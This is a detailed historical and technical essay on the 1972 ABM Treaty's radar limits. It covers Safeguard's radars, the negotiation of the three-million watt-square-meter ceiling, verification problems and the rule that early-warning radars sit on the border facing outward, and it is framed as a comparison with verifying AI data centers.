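# Radar limits in the 1972 ABM Treaty as a verifiable chokepoint, and the comparison with AI data centers

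## How missile defense worked in 1972 and what the treaty limited

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on May 26, 1972, and it entered into force on October 3. The treaty defined an ABM system as any system to counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight. In 1972 such a system consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, and the treaty limited all three.

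A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts through space on a predictable arc. The warhead then falls back through the atmosphere inside a protective shell called a reentry vehicle. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about half an hour to travel between the Soviet Union and the United States, so the defense has at most that long to stop the warhead.

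### Why each side feared the other's defense

Robert McNamara, then the American secretary of defense, set out the reasoning in *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), a speech he gave in San Francisco on September 18, 1967. He said deterrence rested on the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He called this "assured destruction" and said that 400 one-megaton warheads delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry.

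A nationwide defense upsets this calculation even if it is mediocre. A country that struck first would destroy some of its opponent's missiles on the ground, so its interceptors would face a smaller and less organized reply. A defense that could never stop a full attack might stop much of that reply, or its owner might believe that it could. In the first study of the Nike-X defense in 1963, engineers considered an impenetrable defense unreasonable and aimed to reduce damage, according to *Nike-X System*, a chapter in a Bell Laboratories history of the American programs. But McNamara told the San Francisco audience that planners must assume "a worst plausible case", and a planner who does so builds enough missiles to beat the defense that the other side may have in ten years.

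Building a defense therefore encourages the other side to add offense. McNamara argued in the same speech that if the United States deployed a heavy ABM system, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to add enough offensive power to "cancel out our defensive advantage." The press release from the U.S. Department of Defense (1967) calls this the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon." The United States had already reacted to Soviet defenses in much the same way. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara listed the start of a Soviet ABM system around Moscow, and of a second system elsewhere that might have some ABM capability, among the events forcing a decision on an American defense. Soviet ABM work, along with domestic and bureaucratic pressures, also helped persuade Washington to fit its missiles with decoys and with several separately aimed warheads each.

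Interceptors around missile silos protect the owner's ability to strike back without threatening the opponent's ability to retaliate, because they leave the opponent's cities as exposed as before. The Nixon administration listed silo defense as the first purpose of Safeguard, the system it announced in March 1969. But it also listed protecting the population against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch, and the full plan would have spread 12 batteries over the continental United States. Soviet planners had little reason to assume that the radars and interceptors would only ever guard silos.

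### One intercept, step by step

Safeguard is the best-documented example of such a defense, and the United States was building part of it in North Dakota when it signed the treaty. Charles M. Johnson, the scientific and technical director of the Army office in charge, described its equipment in 1970 in *Ballistic-Missile Defense Radars*. The *Safeguard System* chapter of the Bell Laboratories history describes the system as it was built.

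Early-warning radars detect missiles at long range and provide the first notice of an attack, but they do not guide interceptors. The United States had these radars in Alaska, Greenland and England, and they made up the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System.

The Perimeter Acquisition Radar (PAR), housed in a concrete building hardened against nuclear blast, tracked missiles at long range. Time's *The ABM* reported that planners for Sentinel, the system that preceded Safeguard, expected the PAR to detect attacking missiles 10 to 15 minutes after launch, leaving about 15 minutes to respond. The radar searched a wide part of the sky at regular intervals and measured the position of each object it found. About 100 pulses per target, spread over several minutes, gave its computer enough data to predict the object's path. The PAR site then identified the threatening objects and sent their trajectories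 over data links to the missile site. The PAR did not guide interceptors. Launching them also required a human decision, made through a chain of command headed by the president.

The second radar was the Missile Site Radar (MSR), which Johnson called "the battle management radar". It tracked incoming warheads precisely enough to assign and direct two kinds of interceptor against them. The larger interceptor, Spartan, launched first to meet the attack above the atmosphere, at distances of several hundred kilometers. It carried a nuclear warhead powerful enough to destroy a reentry vehicle several kilometers away. The MSR could steer Spartan using target data from the PAR, which considerably extended the area Spartan could cover.

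Some warheads would get past Spartan, along with decoys and chaff (strips of material that reflect radar waves). These are difficult to tell apart in space, where light and heavy objects coast along the same path, but easier to tell apart in the atmosphere, because air slows light objects sooner. The Nike-X engineers planned to have their radars follow each object as it separated from the chaff and estimate its weight and its ballistic coefficient, a measure of how well it keeps its speed against air drag. The defense would then fire at the objects that fell like warheads. However, the engineers assumed that a sophisticated decoy could imitate a warhead until it was so low that the defense might have to fire at it anyway.

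Waiting for the atmosphere to separate decoys from warheads left very little time to intercept, so the system had a second interceptor, Sprint. A gas-driven piston threw Sprint out of its underground cell, and its first stage ignited in the air. The computer used a model of the planned flight to point the MSR where the missile should appear, so that the radar could find it and begin steering it. A typical intercept took place about 10 seconds after launch, at 40,000 feet (12 km) and some 10 nautical miles (19 km) away. Sprint had a much smaller nuclear warhead than Spartan, so the radar had to track more accurately and guide it closer to its target.

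In Nike-Zeus, an American system that preceded Safeguard, a computer on the ground compared the positions of the target and interceptor, kept correcting the predicted meeting point, and finally triggered the detonation at the best moment. Safeguard's interceptors depended on ground radar in the same way, because neither system's interceptors could find a warhead by themselves.

The division of labor between the two Safeguard radars has a physical basis. Johnson summed up the performance of a search radar in one relation:

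σPA/T ∝ Ω/t

Here P is the radar's average power, A the area of its receiving antenna, σ the apparent size of the target to the radar, T the noise in the receiver (expressed as a temperature), Ω the portion of sky to search and t the time allowed for searching it. A radar with more power or a larger antenna covers more sky in the same time. For tracking, the relation is different:

accuracy ∝ PA²Gσ/(λ²T)

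G is the gain of the transmitting antenna, a measure of how tightly it concentrates the beam, and λ is the wavelength. Antenna area matters more here, and a short wavelength helps, at least against targets whose apparent size does not change with wavelength. The PAR accordingly used a fairly long wavelength in the UHF band, and the MSR used a shorter one in the S band. The MSR had less range but finer resolution, with an antenna only about a hundredth of the PAR's area. The PAR's designers had first planned on an even longer wavelength but gave it up, partly because high-altitude nuclear explosions disturb long waves more.

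Power and antenna area appear in both relations, so a radar built large enough to search for missiles at great distances will also track them to some degree. The PAR found objects, followed them and passed on the data, much as an early-warning radar does. In the letter that submitted the treaty to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) distinguished ABM radars from early-warning radars by their role, counting a radar as an ABM radar if it was for target tracking or missile control.

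### From the dish to the phased array

Nike-Zeus used a different radar for each of these jobs. *Nike-Zeus System*, the opening chapter of the Bell Laboratories history, describes an acquisition radar with rotating antennas that updated each object's position every six seconds, and a discrimination radar that could widen its beam to cover a cloud of objects 22 nautical miles across. Two kinds of dish radar did the precise tracking. A target-track radar, with a beam 0.6 degrees wide, followed one target, and a missile-track radar followed one interceptor.

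| Job | Nike-Zeus | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range search | Acquisition radar | PAR, with the MSR at shorter range |
| Sorting warheads from decoys | Discrimination radar, one cloud at a time | PAR and MSR with their computers |
| Precise tracking of targets | Target-track radar, one target each | MSR; PAR data also usable for Spartan |
| Tracking and steering interceptors | Missile-track radar, one interceptor each | MSR |

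The smallest practical Nike-Zeus battery had 24 missiles but only three target-track radars, so it could engage only three targets at a time. If ten warheads had arrived together, or one warhead and nine convincing decoys, seven objects would have gone without a precise track until a radar became free. The Bell engineers rejected buying more radars as a poor use of money. Each additional target would have required another radar, while the attacker needed only another decoy. In January 1963, according to the Army account *Nike Zeus*, officials decided not to deploy the system and to continue the research as Nike-X.

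Nike-X replaced the dishes with phased arrays. A phased-array radar has a fixed flat face covered with thousands of small antenna elements, 5,001 on each of the MSR's four faces and 6,888 on the PAR's single face. It steers its beam electronically by shifting the timing of the wave at each element. To send the beam at an angle α from straight ahead, the radar shifts the phase of each column of elements by 2πd·sin α/λ relative to the column beside it, where d is the distance between columns and λ is the wavelength. The waves from the different columns then line up in that direction. A computer calculates the shifts for the whole face each time the beam changes direction, with small corrections for manufacturing tolerances and frequency. Because the radar has no moving parts, the beam can jump from one part of the sky to another between two pulses, and a single radar can cover a great many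 targets in turn.

Tracking so many objects also required computers that the Nike-Zeus designers had not had. By Johnson's figures, one Safeguard processor could update a trajectory in a millisecond or two and track more than 1,000 objects at once. Johnson, an official whose own office was building the system, believed that phased arrays had led to a solution of the "high-traffic" problem, but conceded that a battle with many targets involved more than repeating a single intercept. Paths cross, calculations queue up, and the defender's own nuclear explosions weaken the radar signals.

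### The treaty's limits

By 1972, then, a defense against a large attack meant phased arrays, and the treaty's drafters wrote rules for radars alongside the rules for missiles. The main provisions of the treaty were these:

| Article | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | Territorial defense | No ABM defense of the national territory and no "base" for one; no regional defense outside the Article III sites |
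| III (a) | Site around the capital | Within a radius of 150 km: up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at launch sites; ABM radars only inside six complexes, each at most 3 km across |
| III (b) | Site around ICBM silos | Within a radius of 150 km: up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at launch sites; two large phased-array ABM radars and up to 18 smaller ABM radars |
| V | Mobile systems | No development, testing or deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles |
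| VI | Other systems | No ABM capability for other missiles, launchers or radars, air-defense missiles included, and no tests of them "in an ABM mode"; new early-warning radars only on the country's periphery, facing outward |
| XII | Verification | Each side to check with its own national technical means; no interference with those of the other side and no deliberate concealment |

The two sites had to be at least 1,300 km apart, which kept them from combining to defend a region. The treaty allowed the existing Soviet system around Moscow and the American one under construction near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The United States had to give up a second complex it had begun in Montana.

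The treaty limited interceptors to 100 at each site and 200 for each country. This limit applied to interceptors at launch sites, but others could be hidden elsewhere, since a Sprint interceptor was a little over eight meters long and would fit in a warehouse. The radar limits addressed this weakness, because a country with a hidden stock of interceptors would still lack the radars to aim them over the rest of its territory. In its letter, the State Department interpreted the word "base" in Article I as forbidding the construction of radars that could support a nationwide defense, even if they were built for another purpose. The two governments also agreed not to deploy other phased-array radars above a fixed power threshold, except for tracking objects in space and for verification. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the radar provisions took "extensive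 and complex technical negotiations".

Neither side sent inspectors to the other's sites under this treaty. Each relied on what Article XII calls national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The treaty banned interference with these, which protected satellites in orbit, for example. It also banned deliberately hiding work that the treaty limited, though neither side had to change its existing construction practices. Questions about compliance went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body that the treaty created and that met in private. Remote verification works best for large objects that stay in place, and Article V's ban on mobile systems ruled out the components that satellites would have had most trouble counting.

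In a protocol of July 3, 1974, the two countries cut the allowance to one site each, Moscow for the Soviet Union and Grand Forks for the United States. The treaty ended on June 13, 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

### Breakout, lead time and chokepoint

Bush withdrew under Article XV, which had been in the treaty from the start and let either country leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". A government willing to cheat would have given no notice. The danger in both cases was breakout, in which a country leaves or breaks the treaty and builds the forbidden defense faster than the other side can respond. Six months is little time to enlarge a missile force, so most of the protection had to come from the time needed to build the defense.

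The lead time of a component is the time from the first observable work on it to its operation. A country can build the parts of a missile defense at the same time, so the part with the longest lead time determines the earliest date the whole system can work. The other side's warning time is that lead time minus the time its analysts need to notice the work and recognize what it is. If this warning time is longer than the other side needs to add missiles or countermeasures, a breakout gains little.

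A chokepoint is a component that a capability requires and that is slow to build, hard to hide and few in number. The large radars of 1972 fit this definition fairly well. The Spartan and Sprint interceptors were useless without them. The full Safeguard plan called for only seven PARs and 12 MSRs, at $150 million to $200 million apiece, or about $3 billion to $4 billion in total. Radar electronics made up a quarter of that cost and computers an eighth. The radar building and the power plant with its equipment accounted for 35 percent, and construction on that scale takes years and is visible in satellite photographs.

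There is no warning if a country has already built suitable radars for a different stated purpose, and there is less warning if smaller radars or other sensors can do the same job.

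## Why negotiators limited radars, and the three-million threshold

The negotiators limited radars as well as interceptors because a government could hide extra interceptors but not the large radars needed to aim them.

### The case for limiting radars

The order in which a country builds the parts of a missile defense affects how much time the other side has to respond. If the country starts by secretly stockpiling interceptors, it still needs years to build the radars, and the other side can respond in that time. If it builds the radars first, presented as serving another purpose, it then only has to produce and deploy the interceptors, which can be much faster.

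This reasoning came up again in the late 1980s, when the contractors McDonnell-Douglas and Lockheed proposed amending the treaty to let the United States use several interceptor sites to defend itself against accidental launches. McDonnell-Douglas argued for at least six sites with 800 interceptors between them. Opponents argued that such a plan would leave both countries with radars, a command network and active production lines. With these in place, they said, either country could add thousands of interceptors before the other could react, and the treaty would no longer protect against breakout.

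Radar limits are also effective because the earth's curvature restricts how far each radar can see. A radar on the ground can see an object at height h out to a distance of roughly √(2rh), where r is the earth's radius of 6,371 km. For a warhead at a height of 100 km, this is about 1,130 km, and adding power does not extend the distance. A defense of a country as wide as the United States or the Soviet Union therefore needs large radars in several regions.

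The treaty put no limit on how far an interceptor could fly. The United States had considered and rejected such a limit during the negotiations, so the placement of radars had to keep a permitted site from protecting the whole country. A plan from the late 1980s called for 100 new long-range interceptors at Grand Forks, which might have covered the continental United States against a few missiles from the north. But a missile fired from a submarine 1,700 km off the coast could reach southern Florida without rising above the Grand Forks radar's horizon. William Graham, the White House science adviser, concluded in 1988 that the site could not protect anything west of the Sierras or east of the Appalachians, where most Americans live, against submarine-launched missiles. The early-warning radars on the coasts would have detected these missiles but were not accurate enough to guide the interceptors.

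The United States and the Soviet Union used large radars for missile defense, but also to warn of attack, track satellites and observe each other's missile tests. Each side also had reason to want the other to have early warning, since a government that trusts its warning system is less likely to fire on a false alarm. The negotiators therefore could not ban all large radars outside the permitted missile defense sites. They had to restrict radars for missile defense while permitting very similar ones for these other uses.

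The danger may have been smaller than this implies, because a large radar is conspicuous and rather fragile, and an attacker would probably destroy it early. A government that relied on a dozen of them for a nationwide defense would be taking a considerable risk. But this weakness does less to reassure planners on the other side, who have to decide years ahead how many missiles to build and cannot count on hitting every radar.

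### What each side asked for

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. On July 28, 1970, the American delegation raised the issue of Soviet early-warning radars, which the West called Hen House. It said that the radars could detect and track warheads at great distances and therefore had "a significant ABM potential." It added that the United States would regard any increase in the surface-to-air missiles defending them as inconsistent with an agreement. *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the collection of side texts to the treaty, lists this position as a unilateral statement, which recorded the American view but did not bind the Soviet Union.

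By March 1972 the delegations had a joint draft with the disputed passages in brackets. President Nixon set the American terms for the final round in Helsinki in *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, which the State Department later published.

The Americans wanted to confine the ABM radars defending the capital to a few small areas, which they called modern ABM radar complexes. This kind of limit is easy to check because an analyst only has to find out whether an ABM radar stands outside the permitted areas, not how powerful the radars inside them are. Nixon told the delegation to open with four complexes and allowed it to go up to six. He also let it accept the Soviet proposal of a 150 km radius for the whole site.

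The Soviet side resisted the same idea for missile fields. The Americans first proposed four complexes for two fields and could go up to six for each field. If the Soviet delegation still refused, the Americans were to explore limits on radar size and number instead. Apart from the four Safeguard radars at the two American sites, no ABM radar at a missile field would exceed one million watt-square meters (average power multiplied by antenna area). A cap on numbers would keep either side from building more radars than its permitted interceptors needed.

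The hardest category was what the delegates called "other large phased-array radars", or OLPARs, which were built for purposes other than missile defense. In his memorandum, Nixon told the delegation to keep pressing for strict limits and mentioned an American "mutual agreement" proposal, which apparently would have barred each side from building such a radar without the other's consent. He also told the delegation to withhold final acceptance of the rule on early-warning radars until the two sides had settled the OLPAR question. That made sense, because a strict rule on early-warning radars would accomplish little if a country could build the same radar and call it something else.

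The breakthrough came in the second half of April, when Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, presented a written formula on other large phased-array radars (OLPARs). The Soviet Union would accept the smallest ABM radar as the ceiling for all OLPARs if the United States dropped its demand for prior consultation. Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, reported the offer that day to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1972). Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department on the American delegation, approved of the text.

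The Soviet offer gave the Americans a fixed size limit that they could check from outside, and it spared Moscow having to ask Washington before building a radar. It was also part of a larger bargain. At the same meeting, Smith sounded Semenov out on a package of one capital site and one missile-field site for each country. He mentioned six radar complexes for the capital and said the Americans could double their proposed number for missile fields. He tied this to Soviet acceptance of limits on submarine-launched missiles, which had no technical connection to radars. Semenov showed strong interest. The Americans had learned that his instructions were to respond to their initiatives and make no new proposal of his own.

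A month later, a few days before the signing, Smith sent Kissinger another *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* listing unresolved issues, including OLPARs. The delegation was still pressing for an agreed statement. If the Soviet side refused, the delegation expected to make a unilateral statement the next morning, which it already had authority to do. The limit would then have had the same standing as the American remarks on Hen House. Smith expected that outcome for another item on the list, the definition of a "heavy" missile. But the two sides did agree on radars, and on May 26 the heads of the delegations initialed a common text that included the three-million figure. Smith does not explain in either message how they arrived at it.

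The negotiators seem to have based the three-million figure on an existing radar. In April the Soviet side had offered the smallest ABM radar as the ceiling, and the agreed statements give three million as the value for both the smaller of the two large radars at a missile-field site and the ceiling on other phased arrays. In the American system, the smaller radar was the Missile Site Radar. These documents give no sign that the negotiators first calculated how much power a missile defense needs.

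| Subject | American opening position, March 1972 | American fallback | Result in May 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars around the capital | Four complexes | Six complexes | Six complexes |
| Radars at missile fields | Four complexes for two fields | Six complexes per field, or a ceiling of one million per radar with a cap on numbers | Two large radars and up to 18 smaller ones, each below the smaller of the two |
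| Other large phased arrays | Strict limits, including a "mutual agreement" proposal | A unilateral American statement | No radars above three million, with exceptions; no duty to consult |

The Americans got the kind of limit on missile-field radars that they had held as a fallback, but with a ceiling three times as high. They gave up the right to be asked before the Soviets built other phased-array radars.

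### Agreed Statements B and F

Article III required each of the 18 smaller ABM radars at a missile-field site to have less "potential" than the smaller of the two large ones, but it gave no number. Agreed Statement B defined a radar's potential as its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters, and stipulated that the potential of the smaller of the large radars "is considered for purposes of the Treaty to be three million."

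The wording fixes the figure by agreement, so the United States did not have to disclose the actual power of the Missile Site Radar, and the Soviet Union did not have to accept an American measurement of it. The limit on the 18 smaller radars did not change if the Missile Site Radar's true product of power and antenna area was somewhat higher or lower.

Agreed Statement F uses the same figure for a broader rule. The two countries agree not to deploy any phased-array radar with a potential above three million, whatever its purpose, unless it falls under one of these exceptions:

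- ABM radars at the sites that Article III permits
- radars at the test ranges covered by Article IV
- early-warning radars covered by Article VI
- radars for tracking objects in outer space
- radars that serve as national technical means of verification

The exception for test ranges depended on knowing where the ranges were. In April 1972 the American delegation named White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific as its own ranges and a site near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as the Soviet one. It added that neither side could put ABM components at any other range without prior agreement. The Soviet delegation answered on May 5 that the two sides had a common understanding of what the ranges were and that they could be identified by national means. It did not list them.

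Agreed Statement F applies only to phased arrays, so it doesn't limit dish radars. This omission posed little danger, because a dish that follows one target at a time is a poor basis for a defense against a large attack. Agreed Statement A also let each side keep any non-phased-array ABM radars already operating around its capital, which in practice protected the older equipment around Moscow.

Agreed Statement F forbids a potential "exceeding three million", and the treaty puts the Missile Site Radar, which aimed Spartan and Sprint, at exactly three million. A country could therefore build an equally powerful phased array, call it an air-defense radar, and stay within the statement. Only Article VI would still restrict that radar, by banning ABM capabilities and tests in an ABM mode. The American delegation said in April 1972 that it would count a radar as tested in an ABM mode if, for example,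 the radar took measurements on a target that flew like a strategic missile during reentry, or worked alongside a test of an ABM interceptor or ABM radar at the same range. At or below three million, the treaty depended on how a country used its radars, which is harder to observe than their size.

### What three million means in range

The definition of potential comes from the physics of searching the sky. Suppose a radar sends out an average power P. If the power spread evenly in all directions, each square meter at a distance R would receive P/(4πR²), because 4πR² is the surface of a sphere of that radius. The antenna concentrates the beam by its gain G, so the target receives PG/(4πR²) per square meter. A target of apparent size σ scatters part of this back, and the echo spreads out over a second sphere on its way home. A receiving antenna of area A then collects a power of

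PGσA/((4π)²R⁴)

The fourth power of the distance appears because the signal spreads out twice. To notice the echo, the radar must collect enough energy to stand out from the noise in its receiver. If the beam rests on one spot for a time b, the ratio S of echo energy to noise energy is

S = PGσAb/((4π)²R⁴kT)

where T is the noise temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

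A searching radar cannot rest on one spot for long. A beam with gain G covers a patch of sky of about 4π/G, so a search area Ω contains about ΩG/(4π) patches. If the radar has a time t for the whole search, each patch gets b = 4πt/(ΩG). Putting this into the equation for S makes the gain cancel:

R⁴ = PAσt/(4πkTΩS)

A narrower beam puts more energy on each patch but has to cover more of them. The two effects balance exactly, so gain and wavelength both cancel out. The main factor left under the designer's control is the product PA, which the treaty calls "potential". This is the relation Johnson gave for Safeguard's search radars, solved for range.

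Other things equal, a radar's range grows with the fourth root of its potential. A radar with a potential of 48 million, 16 times the threshold, has only twice the range of one at the threshold. Doubling the potential adds 19 percent to the range, and a radar that exceeds a limit on potential by 10 percent gains about 2 percent in range.

A radar with a potential of three million would find a warhead with an apparent size of 0.1 square meters at about 540 km. At 7 km per second, a typical speed for an intercontinental warhead, this leaves less than 80 seconds before it arrives. The calculation assumes that the radar searches one steradian (about a sixth of the visible sky) every ten seconds, with a noise temperature of 1,000 kelvin, a required ratio S of 20 and losses of nine-tenths of the signal.

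The 5,001 elements on one face of the Missile Site Radar would fill about 12.5 square meters if they were spaced the usual half wavelength apart, at a wavelength of about 10 cm. That face would reach a potential of three million at a mean power of about 240 kilowatts. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar, whose antenna was a hundred times larger, would have had a potential of about 300 million at the same power. Pave Paws, an American early-warning radar that came into service around 1980, has a working array about 22 meters across on each face, with an area of 380 square meters. At a mean power of roughly 150 kilowatts, one face has a potential of about 57 million.

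| Radar or limit | Potential | Range relative to the threshold | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fallback for missile-field radars, March 1972 | 1 million | 0.76 | 410 km |
| Treaty threshold and Missile Site Radar | 3 million | 1 | 540 km |
| Sixteen times the threshold | 48 million | 2 | 1,080 km |
| Pave Paws, one face | about 57 million | 2.1 | 1,130 km |
| Perimeter Acquisition Radar, at the Missile Site Radar's power | about 300 million | 3.2 | 1,710 km |

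The ranges in the last column would change a good deal with a larger target or a narrower search, but the ratios between them hold as long as the assumptions are the same for every radar. The ratios show that the threshold lay far below the radars that mattered most for long-range search, so nobody could mistake a PAR for a permitted air-defense radar. Lowering the ceiling to the one million that Washington considered in March would have cut the range of a radar at the limit by only a quarter.

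### What the number leaves out

Supporters of the treaty held that a phased array with a potential under three million was too small to be useful for searching the sky for ballistic missiles. The equation supports this for a radar working alone. But if a large early-warning radar supplies a warhead's approximate position, the smaller radar has a smaller area Ω to search. Reducing Ω to a hundredth increases range by a factor of 3.2, the same as a hundredfold increase in potential. Within its small patch, a radar at the threshold could then see as far as a 300-million radar searching the entire area. Safeguard's two radars divided the work in this way. The three-million ceiling was therefore effective only if early-warning radars could not easily pass on such data about warheads over the interior of the country.

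Several small radars can also divide a search area among themselves. Sixteen radars at the threshold, each covering a sixteenth of the area, reach as far as one radar of 48 million watt-square meters covering all of it. Agreed Statement F did not limit how many radars below the threshold a country could build for purposes other than missile defense.

For tracking, the wavelength no longer cancels. The error in a radar's measured direction is roughly the width of its beam divided by the square root of S. A shorter wavelength narrows the beam and, when the radar is already pointed at its target, also raises the gain and therefore S. If power and antenna area stay the same, the error is proportional to the square of the wavelength. (Johnson's tracking relation gives the same result if its "accuracy" means one over the square of the error.) A 10 cm radar therefore has about one forty-ninth the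 error of a 70 cm radar, if the target has the same radar cross-section at both wavelengths. The treaty gives the two radars the same potential, even though the 10 cm radar might guide an interceptor and the 70 cm radar might only warn of an attack.

Even at the same wavelength, radars of equal potential can differ in tracking accuracy. Doubling the antenna area and halving the power leaves the potential unchanged but halves the tracking error. An engineer who wanted the best tracking radar under the limit would choose a large antenna and low power.

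The definition is also incomplete for radars with more than one antenna. Suppose a radar has two identical faces, each with a product of two million. The radar is under the limit if each face is counted separately, but multiplying the faces' combined power by their combined area gives eight million. Other radars transmit from one antenna and receive on a larger one. The search equation uses the receiving area, but Agreed Statement F refers only to "antenna area", without specifying which antenna.

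A radar's potential is hard to verify because photographs can show the size of its antenna but not its mean power. Analysts can measure the antenna once its face is up, and often earlier from the shape of the building. They can estimate mean power from the strength, length and frequency of the radar's pulses, but only after it has started transmitting, when most of the warning time is gone. Before that, they have to rely on indirect signs such as the size of the power plant and the cooling equipment. An operator can also run a radar at reduced power for years, or replace its transmitters later without changing the outside of the building. A radar with 100 square meters of antenna looks the same from orbit whether it has 20 kilowatts of mean power and a potential of two million, or 60 kilowatts and a potential of six million.

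Visits to the radars would have helped with verification. During the talks the Americans had prepared a statement on "selective direct observation", apparently their term for limited on-site inspections, but Nixon instructed the delegation in his memorandum not to make it.

For the largest radars this uncertainty hardly matters. An antenna the size of a Pave Paws face crosses the threshold at about 8 kilowatts, around a twentieth of what the radar actually emits, and nobody would build such a large antenna to run it at so little power. A photograph of the antenna is therefore enough to show that the radar exceeds the threshold. An antenna of some tens of square meters could fall above or below the threshold at plausible power levels, and radars of this size are also the best suited to directing interceptors. The threshold was thus harder to verify for radars like the Missile Site Radar than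 for search radars.

Verifying that a radar exceeds the three-million threshold does not prove a violation, because Agreed Statement F exempts radars used for space tracking or for verification and gives no technical test for either purpose. An intercontinental warhead spends most of its flight in outer space and moves nearly as fast as a satellite in low orbit, so a radar that can find one can generally find the other. A radar used to verify limits on missiles resembles an ABM radar even more closely, since it has to follow the other side's test warheads. The country that builds the radar declares its purpose, and the other side has to judge from the radar's location, direction and design whether the declaration is believable. The Soviet Union later relied on the space-tracking exception to defend its radar near Krasnoyarsk.

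### Proposals to tighten the definition

At the treaty's 1988 review conference, Soviet negotiators proposed discussing a clearer rule for large phased-array radars. The American side refused to discuss one until the Soviet Union had dealt with its radar at Krasnoyarsk. In September 1989 the Soviet Union removed that obstacle by offering to dismantle the radar without conditions. By 1990 American supporters of the treaty were suggesting several remedies.

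One proposal was that neither country should build another large phased-array radar (LPAR) without prior consultation and agreement. The Americans had asked for nearly the same thing in 1972 and had given it up in exchange for the ceiling. Consultation removes the need to define a space-tracking radar, because the builder has to explain each project before construction begins and the other side can ask about its coverage and wavelength. But requiring agreement gives each side a veto, so a country that had to replace an aging early-warning radar would need the consent of the government whose missiles the radar was supposed to detect.

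Another proposal was to cap the total number of LPARs or the number of their faces, each of which covers about a third of the horizon. Counting is much easier than estimating power, and a cap would apply whatever purpose the builder declared. But the Soviet Union had more radars, counting those under construction, while the United States had more faces, since more of its radars looked in two or more directions. So an equal limit on radars would have constrained the Soviet Union more, and an equal limit on faces would have constrained the United States more. Either cap would also have let each country make its permitted radars more powerful.

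The third suggestion was that each side build its space-tracking radars so that they could physically look only upward. Satellites pass overhead, so a radar can track many of them without seeing the horizon, whereas an early-warning radar has to look low to catch missiles as they rise into view. A phased array usually steers its beam no more than about 60 degrees from straight ahead, so one that faces straight up cannot see anything lower than about 30 degrees above the horizon. A warhead on an efficient 10,000 km path comes down at about 22 degrees, so such a radar would not see one aimed at its own site, though it could still track warheads passing high overhead toward targets farther on. The tilt of a radar's face can be seen in photographs taken during construction, and this was the only one of the three proposals that tied a radar's declared purpose to a feature visible to satellites.

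## The rule that early-warning radars stand at the border and face outward

Agreed Statement F let each country build large phased-array radars for early warning, with no limit on their number or power. The only condition was geographic. Under Article VI(b), as published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each side undertakes not to deploy early-warning radars in the future "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward."

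Neither government would have accepted a ban on early-warning radars. The United States already relied on its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, dates the first Soviet early-warning system to August 1970, when two radars entered service. By 1972 Soviet industry had drafted plans for a much larger system of radars and satellites that would let leaders launch their missiles before the attacking warheads landed. Podvig thinks the two original radars had mainly served the missile defense of Moscow, so early warning and missile defense were already hard to separate when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty.

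A technical definition might not have separated early-warning radars from battle-management radars either. In instructions for a later review of the treaty, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, the United States rejected a Soviet proposal to sort radars by their parameters, on the grounds that comparing individual features visible to satellites would yield "only ambiguous conclusions." The arms control analyst Michael Krepon is more confident in technical features. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), he counts operating frequency and design, along with location, among the important ways to tell the two kinds apart. But an analyst can establish location from the first photograph of a construction site, years before the radar transmits.

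### What a radar can see from the border and from inland

The earth's curvature hides low objects from a distant radar, and hills and ground echoes make this worse by keeping the radar from pointing its beam quite level. If the lowest usable beam makes an angle ε with the horizontal, and r is again the earth's radius, then the lowest object the radar can see at range R is at a height of

h = √(r² + R² + 2rR·sin ε) − r

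With a lowest beam angle of 3 degrees above the horizon, the radar cannot detect objects below an altitude of about 130 km at a range of 1,000 km, or below about 810 km at 3,000 km.

Suppose such a radar stands on the border and faces outward, and a warhead is heading for a target near the radar on an efficient 10,000 km path. The warhead enters the beam at a range of about 3,600 km and a height of about 1,100 km, and lands some ten minutes later. This placement works well for early warning because the low-altitude region that the radar misses lies over the sea or other countries, where the defender has nothing to protect.

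An outward-facing radar on the border is poorly placed for defense. If the target is 1,500 km inland, the warhead crosses the border at a height of about 590 km and passes over the radar. The Pechora-class radars that the Soviet Union began building in 1975 could steer their beams up to about 55 degrees above the horizon. One of them would lose this warhead shortly before it passed overhead, with almost 2,000 km and more than five minutes left to fly. More power would not help, because the antenna faces the wrong way. To direct interceptors in the last part of the flight, the defender would need other radars in the interior, but the treaty allowed ABM radars only at the permitted sites and test ranges.

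A border radar could still help those interior radars, because a few minutes of tracking give an estimate of where the warhead is going. By Podvig's figures, a Pechora-class radar receives on an antenna 80 meters across at a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 meters. Its beam is therefore a little over one degree wide, or about 65 km across at a range of 3,000 km. A computer can locate a target to within a fraction of the beam's width, but that is still a rough position, useful mainly for telling a second radar where to search. Article VI(b) did not prevent this kind of handover, and neither did the three-million ceiling. The article only meant that the border radars could not run a missile defense alone.

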